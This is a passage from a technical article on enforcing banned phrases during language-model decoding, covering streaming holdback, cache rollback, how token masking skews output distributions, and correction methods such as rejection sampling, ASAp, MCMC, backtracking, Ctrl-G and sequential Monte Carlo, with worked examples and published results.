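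A finite-state machine that tracks partial matches allows a shorter delay. If "banana" and "nab" are banned and the output so far is "I like ban", the server can release "I like " at once and hold back "ban". If a space comes next, "ban" can no longer be part of a banned phrase, so the server releases it too. The held text has to start at a token boundary because the server deletes whole tokens. If "urban" is a single token, the server has to hold all five letters, even though the possible match begins at the "b".

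Regular expressions can cause much longer delays. After "It wasn't", a pattern that allows a gap of 120 characters may keep the server waiting for most of the next sentence. A pattern with no maximum length can hold up the rest of the reply, so patterns used with streaming should have one.

When generation ends, a server with a string ban has to send the user any text it is still holding back. Otherwise, a reply that properly ends in "ban" will lose its last word if "ban" could be the start of a banned string. Servers face the same problem with stop strings, which end a reply when they appear. matteoserva's *Fix*, a correction to llama.cpp, made the server send any part of a possible stop string it was still holding when the reply ended, instead of dropping it.

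### Returning the model to an earlier state

An ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, stores intermediate results separately for each token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new one. Going back three tokens means deleting the last three sets of entries from this *key-value cache*, which takes very little time. If the software deletes a phrase from the visible text but not from the cache, the model continues as though the phrase were still there.

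firecoperana (2026), in *server*, a change to ik_llama.cpp, fixed string bans that had stopped working and a cache that kept its old entries after a return. The change also dealt with recurrent and hybrid models. These compress some or all of the earlier text into a state that each new token overwrites, so the software can't remove the latest tokens from it. It has to save copies, called checkpoints, and go back to one of those.

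The work needed to enforce a ban then depends on the distance between checkpoints. With one every 100 tokens, deleting a three-token phrase may require the model to process almost 100 earlier tokens again. Processing them together is faster than generating them, but still takes far more work than deleting three cache entries. More frequent checkpoints reduce this work but use more memory. In one user's log for Qwen3 Coder Next, each checkpoint was about 75 MB and took 22 milliseconds to restore and about 110 to create.

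Some samplers also keep a record of earlier draws and use it to adjust later ones. When the text is rewound, that record must be rewound by the same number of tokens. *fix adaptive p sampler rewinding too far back* (dungquixote42, 2026) corrected a sampler in ik_llama.cpp that removed too much of its history when only part of the recent text was deleted. The state of repetition penalties and grammar machines must be rewound too. A grammar machine left in its later state could reject valid text or accept invalid text.

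### Avoiding endless loops

If the deleted token remains the most likely choice, the sampler may draw it again, complete the same phrase and go back once more. Antislop ends this loop by accepting the phrase the second time, so a hard ban needs a different rule.

*Using Finite State Machine (FSM) and Rollback Mechanism to Restrict LLM* (Clay, 2024) describes a program that keeps a list of forbidden tokens for each position. When a banned phrase appears, the program returns to the phrase's first token, adds that token to the list for its position and masks it there from then on, so each return leaves fewer options. If the program later goes back to an earlier position, it should clear the lists for all positions after that one, because the text before them will have changed and a token that led to a violation before may now be harmless.

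Clay's program recognizes phrases by listing the token sequences that can spell them. Three short entries produce a machine with about 150 states, while one that reads characters would need at most 19. When a token fails to continue a match, the published matching function returns to the start state without checking whether that token begins another banned phrase. In "list talk", it treats "list" as the possible start of "listen", so it misses the banned word "talk". The fallback links of an Aho-Corasick machine prevent this error.

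Even with a list for each position, the program may try many unlikely tokens before it finds one that avoids every banned phrase. A limit on how many times the program can go back shortens this search. The backtrack sampler framework has such a limit for a related use, replacing chosen strings with prepared text. In one example, it replaces words such as "So" and "Therefore", at most four times, with a sentence that makes the model reconsider the request. For a hard ban, the software should return an error when it reaches the limit, because continuing without the ban would let the phrase appear.

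## How removing tokens skews the remaining text and how to correct it

A hard ban removes some texts, and their probability has to go to the texts that remain. The usual standard for sharing it out is the target distribution, which scales up the probability of every permitted text by the same factor. If $P(x)$ is the probability that the model writes the text $x$, and $Z$ is the total probability of all permitted texts, then the target gives each permitted text

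$$P^*(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Z}$$

Ideally, an allowed text that was three times as likely as another before the ban would still be three times as likely after it. Masking preserves these ratios among the allowed tokens at a single step, but not among whole texts.

### A model that writes two letters

Melcer and colleagues show the difference with a model that writes two letters, each of them A or B with equal probability. The operator bans AA:

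| Text | Model without a ban | Target distribution | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| BA | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| BB | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

A single A breaks no rule, so the mask blocks nothing at the first letter and the model starts with A half the time. The mask then blocks a second A, so each of these texts becomes AB. Masking gives all of AA's probability to AB, whereas the target divides it equally among the three permitted texts.

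A common measure of the distortion is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With $M$ for the distribution that masking produces, it is

$$\sum_x M(x)\ln\frac{M(x)}{P^*(x)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1/2}{1/3} + 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}\ln\frac{1/4}{1/3} \approx 0.203 - 0.144 = 0.059$$

The result is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.057, so published figures are comparable only if they were calculated with the distributions in the same order.

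The distortion grows when the model gives the banned text a high probability. Suppose the model writes B after an A with a probability of only 0.0001. Masking still produces AB half the time, because B is the only letter allowed after an A. The target gives AB a probability of about 0.0001, so masking produces it about 5,000 times too often.

The same thing happens in real code. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to complete a call to PyTorch, a machine-learning library, that computes the rank of a matrix. The model gave 57% probability to `matrix_rank`, an older name that the installed version no longer had, 19% to the correct new name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. When a mask blocked names that don't exist, `matrix_power` rose to 58%. The mask had to allow the token "matrix" because some valid names begin with it, and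 the model chose that token 60% of the time. After "matrix_", the model put 99.6% on "rank", which the mask blocked, and "power" was the most likely of the remaining options.

### The distortion formula

At each step, masking divides the probability of the chosen token by the remaining mass, the share of probability that the mask leaves in place. Let $r_i$ be the remaining mass at step $i$ of the text $x$, and let $W(x)$ be the product of these values over all $n$ steps. Then

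$$M(x) = \frac{P(x)}{r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n} = \frac{P(x)}{W(x)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{M(x)}{P^*(x)} = \frac{Z}{W(x)}$$

For AB, the remaining mass is 1 at the first letter and 1/2 at the second, so $W = 1/2$. Since $Z = 3/4$, the ratio $Z/W$ is 3/2, which equals 1/2 divided by 1/3. For BA, $W = 1$ and the ratio is 3/4.

$Z$ is the same for every text, so the skew between two texts depends only on $W$. If the mask removes 10% of the probability at each of ten steps in one text and nothing in another, the first becomes $1/0.9^{10} \approx 2.9$ times as likely relative to the second as it should be. Masking therefore favors texts that follow a banned phrase almost to its end and then diverge. With "voice barely above a whisper" on the list, "voice barely above a murmur" gains probability, while a sentence that doesn't mention a voice gains none.

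A sampler could match the target distribution directly if it multiplied each token's probability by the chance that unrestricted generation after that token would finish without a violation. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out that masking in effect sets this chance to 1 for every allowed token. The model doesn't provide the true value, so some methods estimate it in advance, for example using hidden Markov models or groups of parallel drafts called particles. The methods below instead generate text first, then correct for what the ban removed.

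Speculative decoding doesn't change the skew, because it exactly reproduces the main model's distribution, including the effect of any mask on that model. Nie and colleagues confirmed in 33 combinations of model and constraint that the samples matched the masked distribution to within 0.7% of the probability, however far that distribution was from the target.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to sample from the target distribution is to generate a text without the ban, discard it if it contains a violation, and start again. The accepted texts follow the target distribution exactly, because the software discards whole texts and never changes the model's token probabilities.

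The cost depends on how often the model breaks the ban. Melcer and colleagues assume that each token has the same probability $p$ of causing a violation. A text of $d$ tokens then gets through with probability $(1-p)^d$, so the software needs on average

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)^d}$$

attempts. With $p = 0.01$ and $d = 500$, that is about 152. Most of these attempts are short, since the software can stop at the first violation. The total comes to about 15,000 model evaluations, a generation ratio of about 30. Doubling the length to 1,000 tokens squares the number of attempts, to about 23,000.

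Rejection sampling adds little computation when the banned phrase is rare. If 2% of replies contain the phrase, an acceptable reply takes 1.02 attempts on average. The main drawback is that the server can't stream the reply, because a banned phrase near the end would force it to start over.

The target distribution can favor short replies more than an operator wants. If 1% of tokens cause a violation, a 100-token reply avoids one 37% of the time and a 500-token reply 0.7% of the time. The ban therefore multiplies the odds of the shorter reply relative to the longer one by about 56, and even an exact sampler would reproduce this shift.

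### Remembering the texts that failed

Rejection sampling can draw the same banned text repeatedly. A program can avoid this by recording each rejected text and subtracting its probability before the next draw. In the two-letter example, suppose the first attempt is AA. Without AA, texts that begin with A have a total probability of 1/4 and texts that begin with B have 1/2. The program rescales these to 1/3 and 2/3 and allows only B after an A. The second attempt can't fail, and each permitted text has a probability of 1/3.

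*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ASAp (Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures), which generates every sample with a mask, so no sample fails. After each sample, the program works back from the end of the text, computes how much probability the mask removed along the way, and lowers its estimates for the tokens that led to those removals. The next sample uses the new estimates. Melcer and colleagues instead describe ASAp as an exact method that starts again after every rejected text.

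In an example from Park and colleagues, a model is asked for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and a required format allows only 00000 and five-digit strings that start with 1. Without the format, the model's strings end in 1 about 90% of the time. With a mask that enforces the format, this drops to 30%, because the model often starts with 0 and can then only complete 00000. After ASAp generates 00000, it records that the model would almost never produce that string without the mask, and it rarely starts with 0 again.

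This version reaches the target only after many samples from the same prompt. Its first sample is an ordinary masked one, so it doesn't help a chatbot that writes one reply to each message. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem, and on some problems the distribution still barely improved. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) reports that ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single sample under a full grammar for SQL, the database language, and stored another 7 to 8 megabytes for every generated token. The paper's own method, a small correction trained in advance, took 3 to 4 seconds.

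*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method, CARS, that rules out more text after each failure. CARS generates text without a mask, which keeps the result exact. At every position in a sample, it uses the constraint checker to find all the tokens that would have been invalid there and removes them all from later draws, not only the one the model generated. With a small grammar for sums, one failed attempt removes 63% of the probability, compared with 9% when only the failed text is recorded. CARS needed 440 attempts to produce 100 valid XML files, while plain rejection sampling didn't finish within 2,000.

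These gains depend on later texts beginning like earlier ones. Parys and colleagues warn that CARS works poorly when violations come late and have no common beginning, because each failure then rules out very little. This is usually true of phrase bans in free prose, since the phrase can follow many different openings. Once two long replies have diverged, a failure in one gives the program no information about the other. When the reply is long and the phrase is common, these methods can take nearly as much computation as rejection sampling.

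### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Another approach starts from a masked text and improves it in a fixed number of steps. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard family of methods for sampling from distributions that are hard to sample from directly:

1. Generate a text with a mask.
2. Cut the text at some point and write a new ending, again with the mask.
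3. Compare the new text with the current one and, with a certain probability, replace the current text with it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a chosen number of times and output the current text.

The probability in step 3 comes from the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which compares how likely the target makes each text with how likely the masked sampler was to propose it. Computing $Z$ would be impossible in practice, but it cancels out. In the simplest variant, called Restart, the program always cuts at the beginning and writes a whole new text. Most of the other terms then cancel too, and the program accepts the new text $y$ in place of the current text $x$ with probability

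$$\min\left(1, \frac{W(y)}{W(x)}\right)$$

If the mask removed much of the probability mass while a text was being generated, that text has a small $W$, and the program readily accepts a replacement. In the two-letter example, it always accepts BA in place of AB, but accepts AB in place of BA only half the time. The share of AB falls from 50% to 37.5% after one step and 34.4% after two, close to the target of 33.3%.

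Every text the chain visits complies with the ban, and the distribution approaches the target as the number of steps grows. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues measured the KL divergence after ten steps. It was about five times smaller than with masking alone when they used Restart, and two to two and a half times smaller when the program kept part of the text. Parys and colleagues criticize them for not giving a rule for how many steps are enough. Each Restart step requires generating one more complete text, so ten steps bring the generation ratio to about 11. Since Restart's proposals don't depend on the current text, a server can generate all eleven texts in one batch to reduce the waiting time.

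The method can only choose among the texts the masked sampler proposes. If nearly all of them are poor, as with a ban on a common letter, ten steps may not produce a good one.

### Backtracking by a random distance

Masking deletes only the token that caused the violation, while rejection sampling deletes the whole text. Melcer and colleagues' method, *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, deletes a random amount in between:

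1. Generate tokens without a mask until one of them causes a violation.
2. Subtract the probability of the violating text from the distribution, as ASAp does.
3. Go through the text from its first token. Keep each token with a probability equal to its new probability divided by its old one, or always if the new one is higher.
4. At the first token that fails this test, delete it and everything after it, and draw a different token in its place.
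5. Continue generating from there.

Steps 3 and 4 are the acceptance test from speculative decoding. The distribution before the subtraction replaces the draft model's, and the distribution after it replaces the main model's. These two distributions are nearly identical, so the program usually keeps most of the text.

A short formula gives the distance. Let $w_k$ be the probability that the model, having written the first $k$ tokens, continues with exactly the tokens that led to the violation. The chance of keeping at least $k$ tokens works out as

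$$\frac{1 - w_k}{1 - w_0}$$

For a long text, $w_0$ is almost zero, so the chance is about $1 - w_k$. Suppose the model has written "She sat there, almost catatonic". "Cat" had a probability of 0.1 after "almost", and "atonic" had a probability of 0.98 after "cat". The program keeps "cat" only 2% of the time. It goes back to "almost" about 88% of the time and further back the remaining 10%. The Antislop sampler would always return to "almost". If a violation was nearly inevitable many tokens earlier, Melcer and colleagues' program goes back that far, even if the banned phrase is short.

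The result is still an approximation. In the two-letter example, the program draws AA a quarter of the time. It then keeps the first A with probability 2/3 and writes AB, and otherwise starts again with B. AB's total probability is therefore $1/4 + 1/4 \times 2/3 = 5/12$, or about 42%, halfway between masking and the target. The program reconsiders the first A only after drawing AA, because AB breaks no rule. To be exact, it would also have to reconsider the A after drawing AB.

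Melcer and colleagues measured the distortion with a simulated model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. They drew 10,000 texts with each method:

| Banned texts | KL, masking | KL, random backtracking | KL, ASAp | Ratio, random backtracking | Ratio, ASAp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AAA | 0.0075 | 0.0046 | 0.0014 | 1.004 | 1.020 |
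| AAA, AAB, ABA, BAA | 0.0504 | 0.0224 | 0.0013 | 1.024 | 1.093 |
| all that begin with A, except AAC | 0.3836 | 0.1540 | 0.0014 | 1.205 | 1.232 |

The value of 0.0014 without a ban is random variation, so Melcer and colleagues' version of ASAp matches the target as closely as the test can detect. Random backtracking removes roughly half of the distortion that masking causes. These texts are only three letters long, so starting again takes very little computation, and the small differences in generation ratio are weak evidence about longer texts.

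Li and colleagues' AdapTrack applies a similar test at each new position, before any violation occurs. It uses the constraint checker to find the invalid next tokens and adds up their probability. If the total is high, it may backtrack immediately. In the PyTorch example, it reaches "matrix_", finds that 99.6% of the probability is on invalid tokens, and lowers the probability of "matrix" from 60% to 0.55%. It therefore keeps "matrix" less than 1% of the time and otherwise tries another beginning, such as the one that leads to `linalg.matrix_rank`. In the two-letter example, AdapTrack gives AB a probability of exactly 1/3, because it tests whether to keep the first A before it generates the second letter.

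Li and colleagues prove that AdapTrack always returns a permitted text and that the texts it has explored appear in the right proportions to each other. The proof doesn't cover texts in branches that AdapTrack never entered, which the program assumes are valid. In completing names from a programming library, AdapTrack needed on average 20% more model evaluations than masking when most of the names the model rated likely were valid, and 60% more when most were not. Going back at most eight tokens gave nearly all the benefit, so an operator can limit how far the program goes back. AdapTrack also needs the full mask at every new position, whereas Melcer and colleagues' program only checks the token it drew. Both checks are fast for a list of fixed phrases.

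### Writing without a vowel

Melcer and colleagues tested the methods on a ban that almost every text breaks. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, 25 prompts that combined five tasks, such as describing elephants or explaining how to tie a tie, with a ban on one of the five vowels. Each method wrote up to 200 tokens per prompt, with a limit of 2,000 model evaluations. Four AI researchers each rated 25 texts without knowing which method had produced them. They scored quality from 1 to 5 and how well the text respected the intent of the ban from 1 to 3. Any text that contained the banned letter automatically got a 1 for intent.

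| Method | Quality (1–5) | Respect for intent (1–3) | Generation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban in sampling | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.00 |
| Random backtracking | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.20 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

The model failed to follow the instruction in every prompt when nothing enforced it. Masking kept the letter out but often damaged the words. With "i" banned, the instructions for tying a tie gave lengths in "unches". With "a" banned, a history of artificial intelligence mentioned "computionl modeles" and used Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. With "u" banned, another history switched to Russian for "computer science". In each case, the model had begun a word that needed the banned letter and couldn't go back and change it, so it could continue only with misspellings, accents or other alphabets.

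Random backtracking usually found other words. Its story without an "e" is about a knight in "a quaint, old-world town", and most of it reads naturally. But without an "a", it attributed the Mona Lisa to "Leonymus Léonifor de Vinci", and its instructions for tying a tie would be hard to follow.

ASAp follows the target most closely in theory, but it reached the limit of 2,000 evaluations before producing usable text. For several prompts it returned only a word or two, such as "To create". Its generation ratio of 321 mainly reflects that limit divided by a handful of tokens, and finishing 200 tokens could have taken far more evaluations. Some raters also gave these fragments low marks for intent, so that score doesn't show that ASAp's outputs got around the ban.

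The experiment is small, with 25 texts per method and one rater for each text. The gap between masking and random backtracking is still easy to believe because the damage is visible in the samples. The average overhead is less certain. The generation ratio averaged 4.20 with a standard deviation of 4.53, so some texts took many times longer than others.

### Invented names in code

A second experiment banned calls to functions that don't exist, an error that Starcoder2, a model for writing code, seldom makes. Melcer and colleagues built a detector for such names on Pyright, a program that checks Python code. The detector flags a name only if no later code could make it valid. Starcoder2 produced five solutions to each task in BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks. All methods used the same random seed, so their solutions differed only after the detector flagged a name.

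With the 15-billion-parameter version of the model, at least one solution differed in 233 tasks, about a fifth of the total. On those tasks, the results were:

| Method | Solutions that passed the tests | Solutions without a name error | Generation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 21.4% | 83.1% | 1.000 |
| Masking | 22.1% | 93.0% | 1.005 |
| Random backtracking | 25.9% | 97.6% | 1.080 |
| ASAp | 26.1% | 97.6% | 1.555 |

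Masking removed more than half of the name errors but barely increased the share of programs that worked. When the mask blocked an invented name partway through, the model had to complete it as an existing name, which often did the wrong thing. Random backtracking gained nearly as much as ASAp with a fraction of the extra work. Results were similar for the smaller version of the model, although ASAp's lead was slightly larger, at 15.2% of solutions against 14.5%.

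The ban had far less effect over the whole benchmark. The share of working solutions rose from 30.6% without a ban to 30.8% with masking and 31.6% with either correction, and ASAp's generation ratio averaged only 1.11. Some cases were still very slow because ASAp restarts from the first token even if the invented name comes near the end of a long program.

### When the skew is small and when it is large

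An operator can estimate an upper limit on the distortion without computing any of these formulas, by generating replies without the ban and counting how many break it. If 20 out of 1,000 contain a banned phrase, masking misplaces at most about 2% of the probability. The limit holds because masking and the target both divide the probability of each permitted text by a number no greater than 1, so neither makes a permitted text less likely than it was before the ban. They therefore agree on at least $Z$ of the total probability, and masking can misplace at most $1 - Z$, the share of texts that break the ban when nothing enforces it. In the two-letter example, the limit is 1/4 and the actual distortion is 1/6.

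Banning a list of rare phrases therefore barely distorts the replies as a whole. The limit only covers how many replies change, so the affected ones can still read badly. Readers won't notice masking "the" after "at", but masking the second half of "catatonic" spoils the sentence in nearly every affected reply. Backtracking to the start of the phrase fixes such cases with little extra computation, and rejection sampling gives the exact target distribution with about 2% more attempts.

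When most texts would break the ban, the limit no longer helps, and the skew can be almost total. Nie and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write strings of 16 brackets, correctly paired and nested at most three deep. Without a mask, the model would have produced a valid string about once in ten million attempts. With a mask, every string was valid, but 99.6% of the probability was misplaced. For JSON formats with only 3 to 24 valid outputs, between 17% and 68% was misplaced.

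A high rate of violations doesn't always cause a skew. Nie and colleagues prove that masking matches the target exactly if, at every step, all the allowed tokens have the same chance of leading to a permitted text. Suppose the operator of the two-letter model bans every text that ends in A. Half of all texts break this ban, but the chance of a violation is the same whether the first letter is A or B. Masking then gives AB and BB a probability of 1/2 each, which matches the target. A ban on a common vowel is far from meeting this condition, because some words need the letter and others don't, and the model settles on one or the other several tokens before the mask has anything to block.

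## Weighting each token by the chance of a later violation

Rejection sampling, ASAp and backtracking correct the output after the model violates the ban. Lookahead adjusts each token's probability before sampling, using an estimate of how likely the text is to stay free of violations after that token.

### The exact rule

Let $x$ be the text so far and $p(v \mid x)$ the model's probability for the next token $v$. Let $h(xv)$ be the chance that the model, continuing after $v$ without a ban, would finish the text without a violation. The sampler should then draw $v$ with probability

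$$p^*(v \mid x) = \frac{p(v \mid x)\, h(xv)}{h(x)}$$

Dividing by $h(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, because $h(x)$ is the average of $h(xv)$ over all next tokens. When these probabilities are multiplied over a whole text, the $h$ in each numerator cancels with the denominator of the next step. The only values of $h$ left are the last numerator, which is 1 for a finished text without a violation, and the first denominator, which is $Z$. The text therefore has probability $P(x)/Z$, as in the target distribution.

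Suppose a model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the operator bans "11". Five of the eight strings are allowed, so each should have probability 1/5. If the first digit is 0, only the ending "11" breaks the ban, and the chance of success is 3/4. If the first digit is 1, the next one has to be 0, so the chance is 1/2. Multiplying both by the model's probability of 1/2 gives 3/8 and 1/4, which rescale to 3/5 and 2/5. A mask blocks nothing at this point and leaves both at 1/2. The later digits follow in the same way:

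| String | Exact rule | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 |
| 001 | 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 |
| 010 | 3/5 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/5 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4 |
| 100 | 2/5 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/5 | 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| 101 | 2/5 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/5 | 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4 |

The software can find these chances without listing the strings. The finite-state machine for this ban has two allowed states, one for texts that end in 1 and one for all others. Starting from the end of the text, the software fills in a table of the chance of success:

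| Digits left | Last digit is not 1 | Last digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Each entry is the average of the entries in the row above for the two possible next digits, with a violation counting as zero. The 5/8 in the last row is $Z$. For 100 digits, the table has about 200 entries, while there are about $10^{30}$ possible strings.

### Why a large model has no such table

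The table is small because the digits don't depend on what came before, so all texts in the same machine state have the same chance of success. A language model's next-token probabilities, however, depend on the whole text, so two texts that leave the machine in the same state can have very different chances of leading to a banned phrase. Computing the exact chance then requires a sum over every possible continuation, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 100 tokens left, there are $10^{500}$ of them. According to *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, the calculation is intractable even for a rule as simple as ending the sentence with "dog".

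Estimating the chance by simulation is also too slow. Writing 100 trial continuations of 100 tokens for each of the 20 most likely next tokens would take 200,000 model evaluations per token of output. Practical methods either use a simpler model to estimate the chance or compare a limited number of partial texts.

### Guidance from a hidden Markov model

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which uses a simpler model called a *hidden Markov model*. This model has a fixed number of hidden states. At each step, it picks its next hidden state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current one. It then draws a token at random, with probabilities that depend only on the new hidden state. A text only makes some hidden states more likely than others, whereas it determines the state of a finite-state machine exactly.

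Ctrl-G works in four steps:

1. Let the language model write many texts without a ban, and train the hidden Markov model to imitate them. This is called distillation. For TULU2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues used 5 million texts. Their hidden Markov model had 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters.
2. Build a finite-state machine that reads tokens and accepts only permitted texts.
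3. For every position $t$, hidden state $z$ and machine state $s$, compute the chance $C_t(z,s)$ that the finished text will be acceptable. At the last position, this is 1 if $s$ is an accept state and 0 otherwise. Then work backward:

$$C_t(z,s) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \sum_v p(v \mid z')\, C_{t+1}(z', \delta(s,v))$$

4. At each step of generation, compute how likely each hidden state would be after each candidate token, and average $C_t$ accordingly. Multiply the language model's probability for the token by this average, rescale, and draw.

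The third step uses the table for "11" with hidden states added. A forbidden machine state has a chance of zero at every position, so a token that completes a banned phrase always gets weight zero. The ban therefore holds however inaccurate the hidden Markov model is. The model's errors affect only how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens.

Suppose "voice barely above a whisper" is banned, and the model gives "barely" a probability of 0.3 after "voice" and would complete the phrase 95% of the time from there. Exact lookahead multiplies 0.3 by 0.05, the chance of avoiding the phrase. If the other continuations are safe, the probability of "barely" drops to about 2% after renormalization. A mask would change nothing until "whisper". A hidden Markov model can lower the probability of "barely" this way only if its hidden states record that "whisper" usually follows the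 earlier words of the phrase.

#### Time and memory

Generating $n$ tokens takes time proportional to $nmh^2$, where $h$ is the number of hidden states and $m$ is the number of edges in the machine. Tokens that lead from one machine state to the same next state count as one edge. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the time per token grew roughly linearly with the machine's size, and the extra time per token stayed constant as the text got longer.

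Long ban lists require a lot of memory. For replies of 500 tokens, 32,768 hidden states and the eight allowed states of the "banana" and "nab" machine, the table has about 130 million entries, or 260 MB at two bytes each. For a list of 1,000 phrases with 20,001 states, the table would need about 655 GB.

Looking only 20 tokens ahead would reduce this to about 1.3 GB, because the software could use the same layer of the table at every position. It would also weaken the target distribution's bias toward short replies. With a 1% chance of a violation per token, the exact rule multiplies the odds of ending the text now, rather than writing 500 more tokens, by about 150. A 20-token limit lowers that factor to about 1.2. But the output would no longer follow the target distribution, and an operator would have to test how well the limit works.

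#### Published results

Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on these tasks:

| Task | Constraint | Result with Ctrl-G | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from 3 to 5 given concepts | required words | 100% complied; BLEU 31.5 | BLEU 29.0 for an earlier method with a hidden Markov model |
| Filling gaps in stories, 40% of the text missing | required text in a fixed order | BLEU 57.2 | BLEU 53.8 for a model trained on the task |
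| Continuing a story | required phrases and length | 100% complied; quality 3.96 of 5 | GPT-4: 59%; quality 4.26 |
| Inserting text into a story | required phrases and length | 100% complied; quality 3.59 of 5 | GPT-4: 27%; quality 3.10 |
| School mathematics, 293 problems | required numbers | 28.3% correct | 3.4 points lower without Ctrl-G |

BLEU measures how closely a text matches reference texts written by people. Human raters gave the quality scores. For the story tasks, each system generated 128 versions and output the one with the highest probability under its model.

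None of these tests involves a ban, and Zhang and colleagues mention banning bad words only as future work. The results probably overstate what Ctrl-G would add to a phrase ban. A mask handles required words badly because it lets the model delay them. In the paper's example, a program that had to end a sentence with "in the park" wrote unrelated text and attached the phrase at the end. With a phrase ban, the text complies from the start, so the model has nothing to delay.

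#### Patterns with very large machines

Ctrl-G needs a deterministic machine, which can be enormous for some patterns. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) presents NFA-LM, a program that instead uses the much smaller nondeterministic machine and estimates the chance of success from random samples of acceptable endings.

They tested it on 500 rules about keywords, such as requiring one to appear on both sides of "and". With Google's Gemma 4 E2B, XGrammar's mask satisfied all 500 in an average of 2.5 seconds. But the texts averaged only 1.84 when a language model graded them from 1 to 4. In one output, the model wrote "end" dozens of times before it met the requirement. Ctrl-G scored 2.71 but finished only 217 cases within the 256-second limit. NFA-LM completed all 500 in an average of 28.5 seconds and scored 2.48. The scores cover only successful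 texts, so Ctrl-G's average comes from a smaller and probably easier set.

Sun and Meel prove that their estimate is close to the hidden Markov model's value, but they don't bound the difference between that value and the language model's. A ban adds another difficulty because a small machine can recognize violations of a pattern such as "a", any 20 characters, then "c", but the machine for permitted texts may be much larger. The software could instead estimate the chance of a violation and subtract it from 1, but when a violation is almost certain, a small relative error in the estimate causes a large relative error in the result.

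For grammars with nesting, *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) extends the same kind of guidance to pushdown automata.

### Comparing several texts

The second approach needs no helper model. *Importance sampling* draws several texts with a mask and gives each one a weight $W$, the product of the probability mass left after masking at each step. It then picks one text with probability proportional to its weight. In the "11" example, 000 and 001 have $W = 1$ and masked probability 1/8, while the other three strings have $W = 1/2$ and masked probability 1/4. Masked probability times weight is 1/8 for all five strings, so with enough draws the method approaches the target distribution.

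Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the number of texts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the masked distribution. A divergence of 10 nats gives a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

#### DISC

*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes Dynamic Importance Sampling for Constrained Decoding (DISC), which adapts the number of draws to the difficulty of the constraint. The program draws a masked text and accepts it with probability $W$, repeating this up to $K$ times until it accepts one. If all $K$ attempts fail, it draws $K$ new texts and picks one by importance sampling.

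In the "11" example, DISC always accepts 000 and accepts 010 half the time. It accepts 5/8 of its draws overall, the same share as rejection sampling without a mask. The acceptance rate is always $Z$, so DISC doesn't reduce the number of draws needed when violations are common. Its advantage is that it returns a permitted text even when it reaches its limit on attempts. If 2% of replies would break the ban, four attempts all fail only about once in six million cases, so the output follows the target distribution almost exactly.

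The published tests use lists of allowed outputs, not bans. In one task, a model had to match a name in an article to the right Wikipedia page from 5.9 million titles. The average score for one of the two models rose from 0.768 with masking to 0.800 with $K = 4$. On a retrieval task, raising $K$ from 1 to 4 improved the relevance score from 0.640 to 0.735 but increased the running time from 20 to 77 seconds.

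#### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling finishes every text before it compares them, even those that went wrong early. *Sequential Monte Carlo* compares them along the way. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called particles, and for a ban it repeats three steps:

1. Extend each unfinished text by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply the weight of each text by the remaining mass at that step.
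3. If a few texts hold most of the weight, draw a new set of the same size from the old one, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and make the weights equal again. Heavy texts may appear several times and light ones disappear.

Suppose one of ten texts has reached "almost cat", where the remaining mass after masking "atonic" is 0.02. That text's weight falls by a factor of 50, so the program will very probably drop it, either at the next resampling or when it picks the final text. But if all ten texts reach "cat" together, their weights fall equally and the program has no better text to copy.

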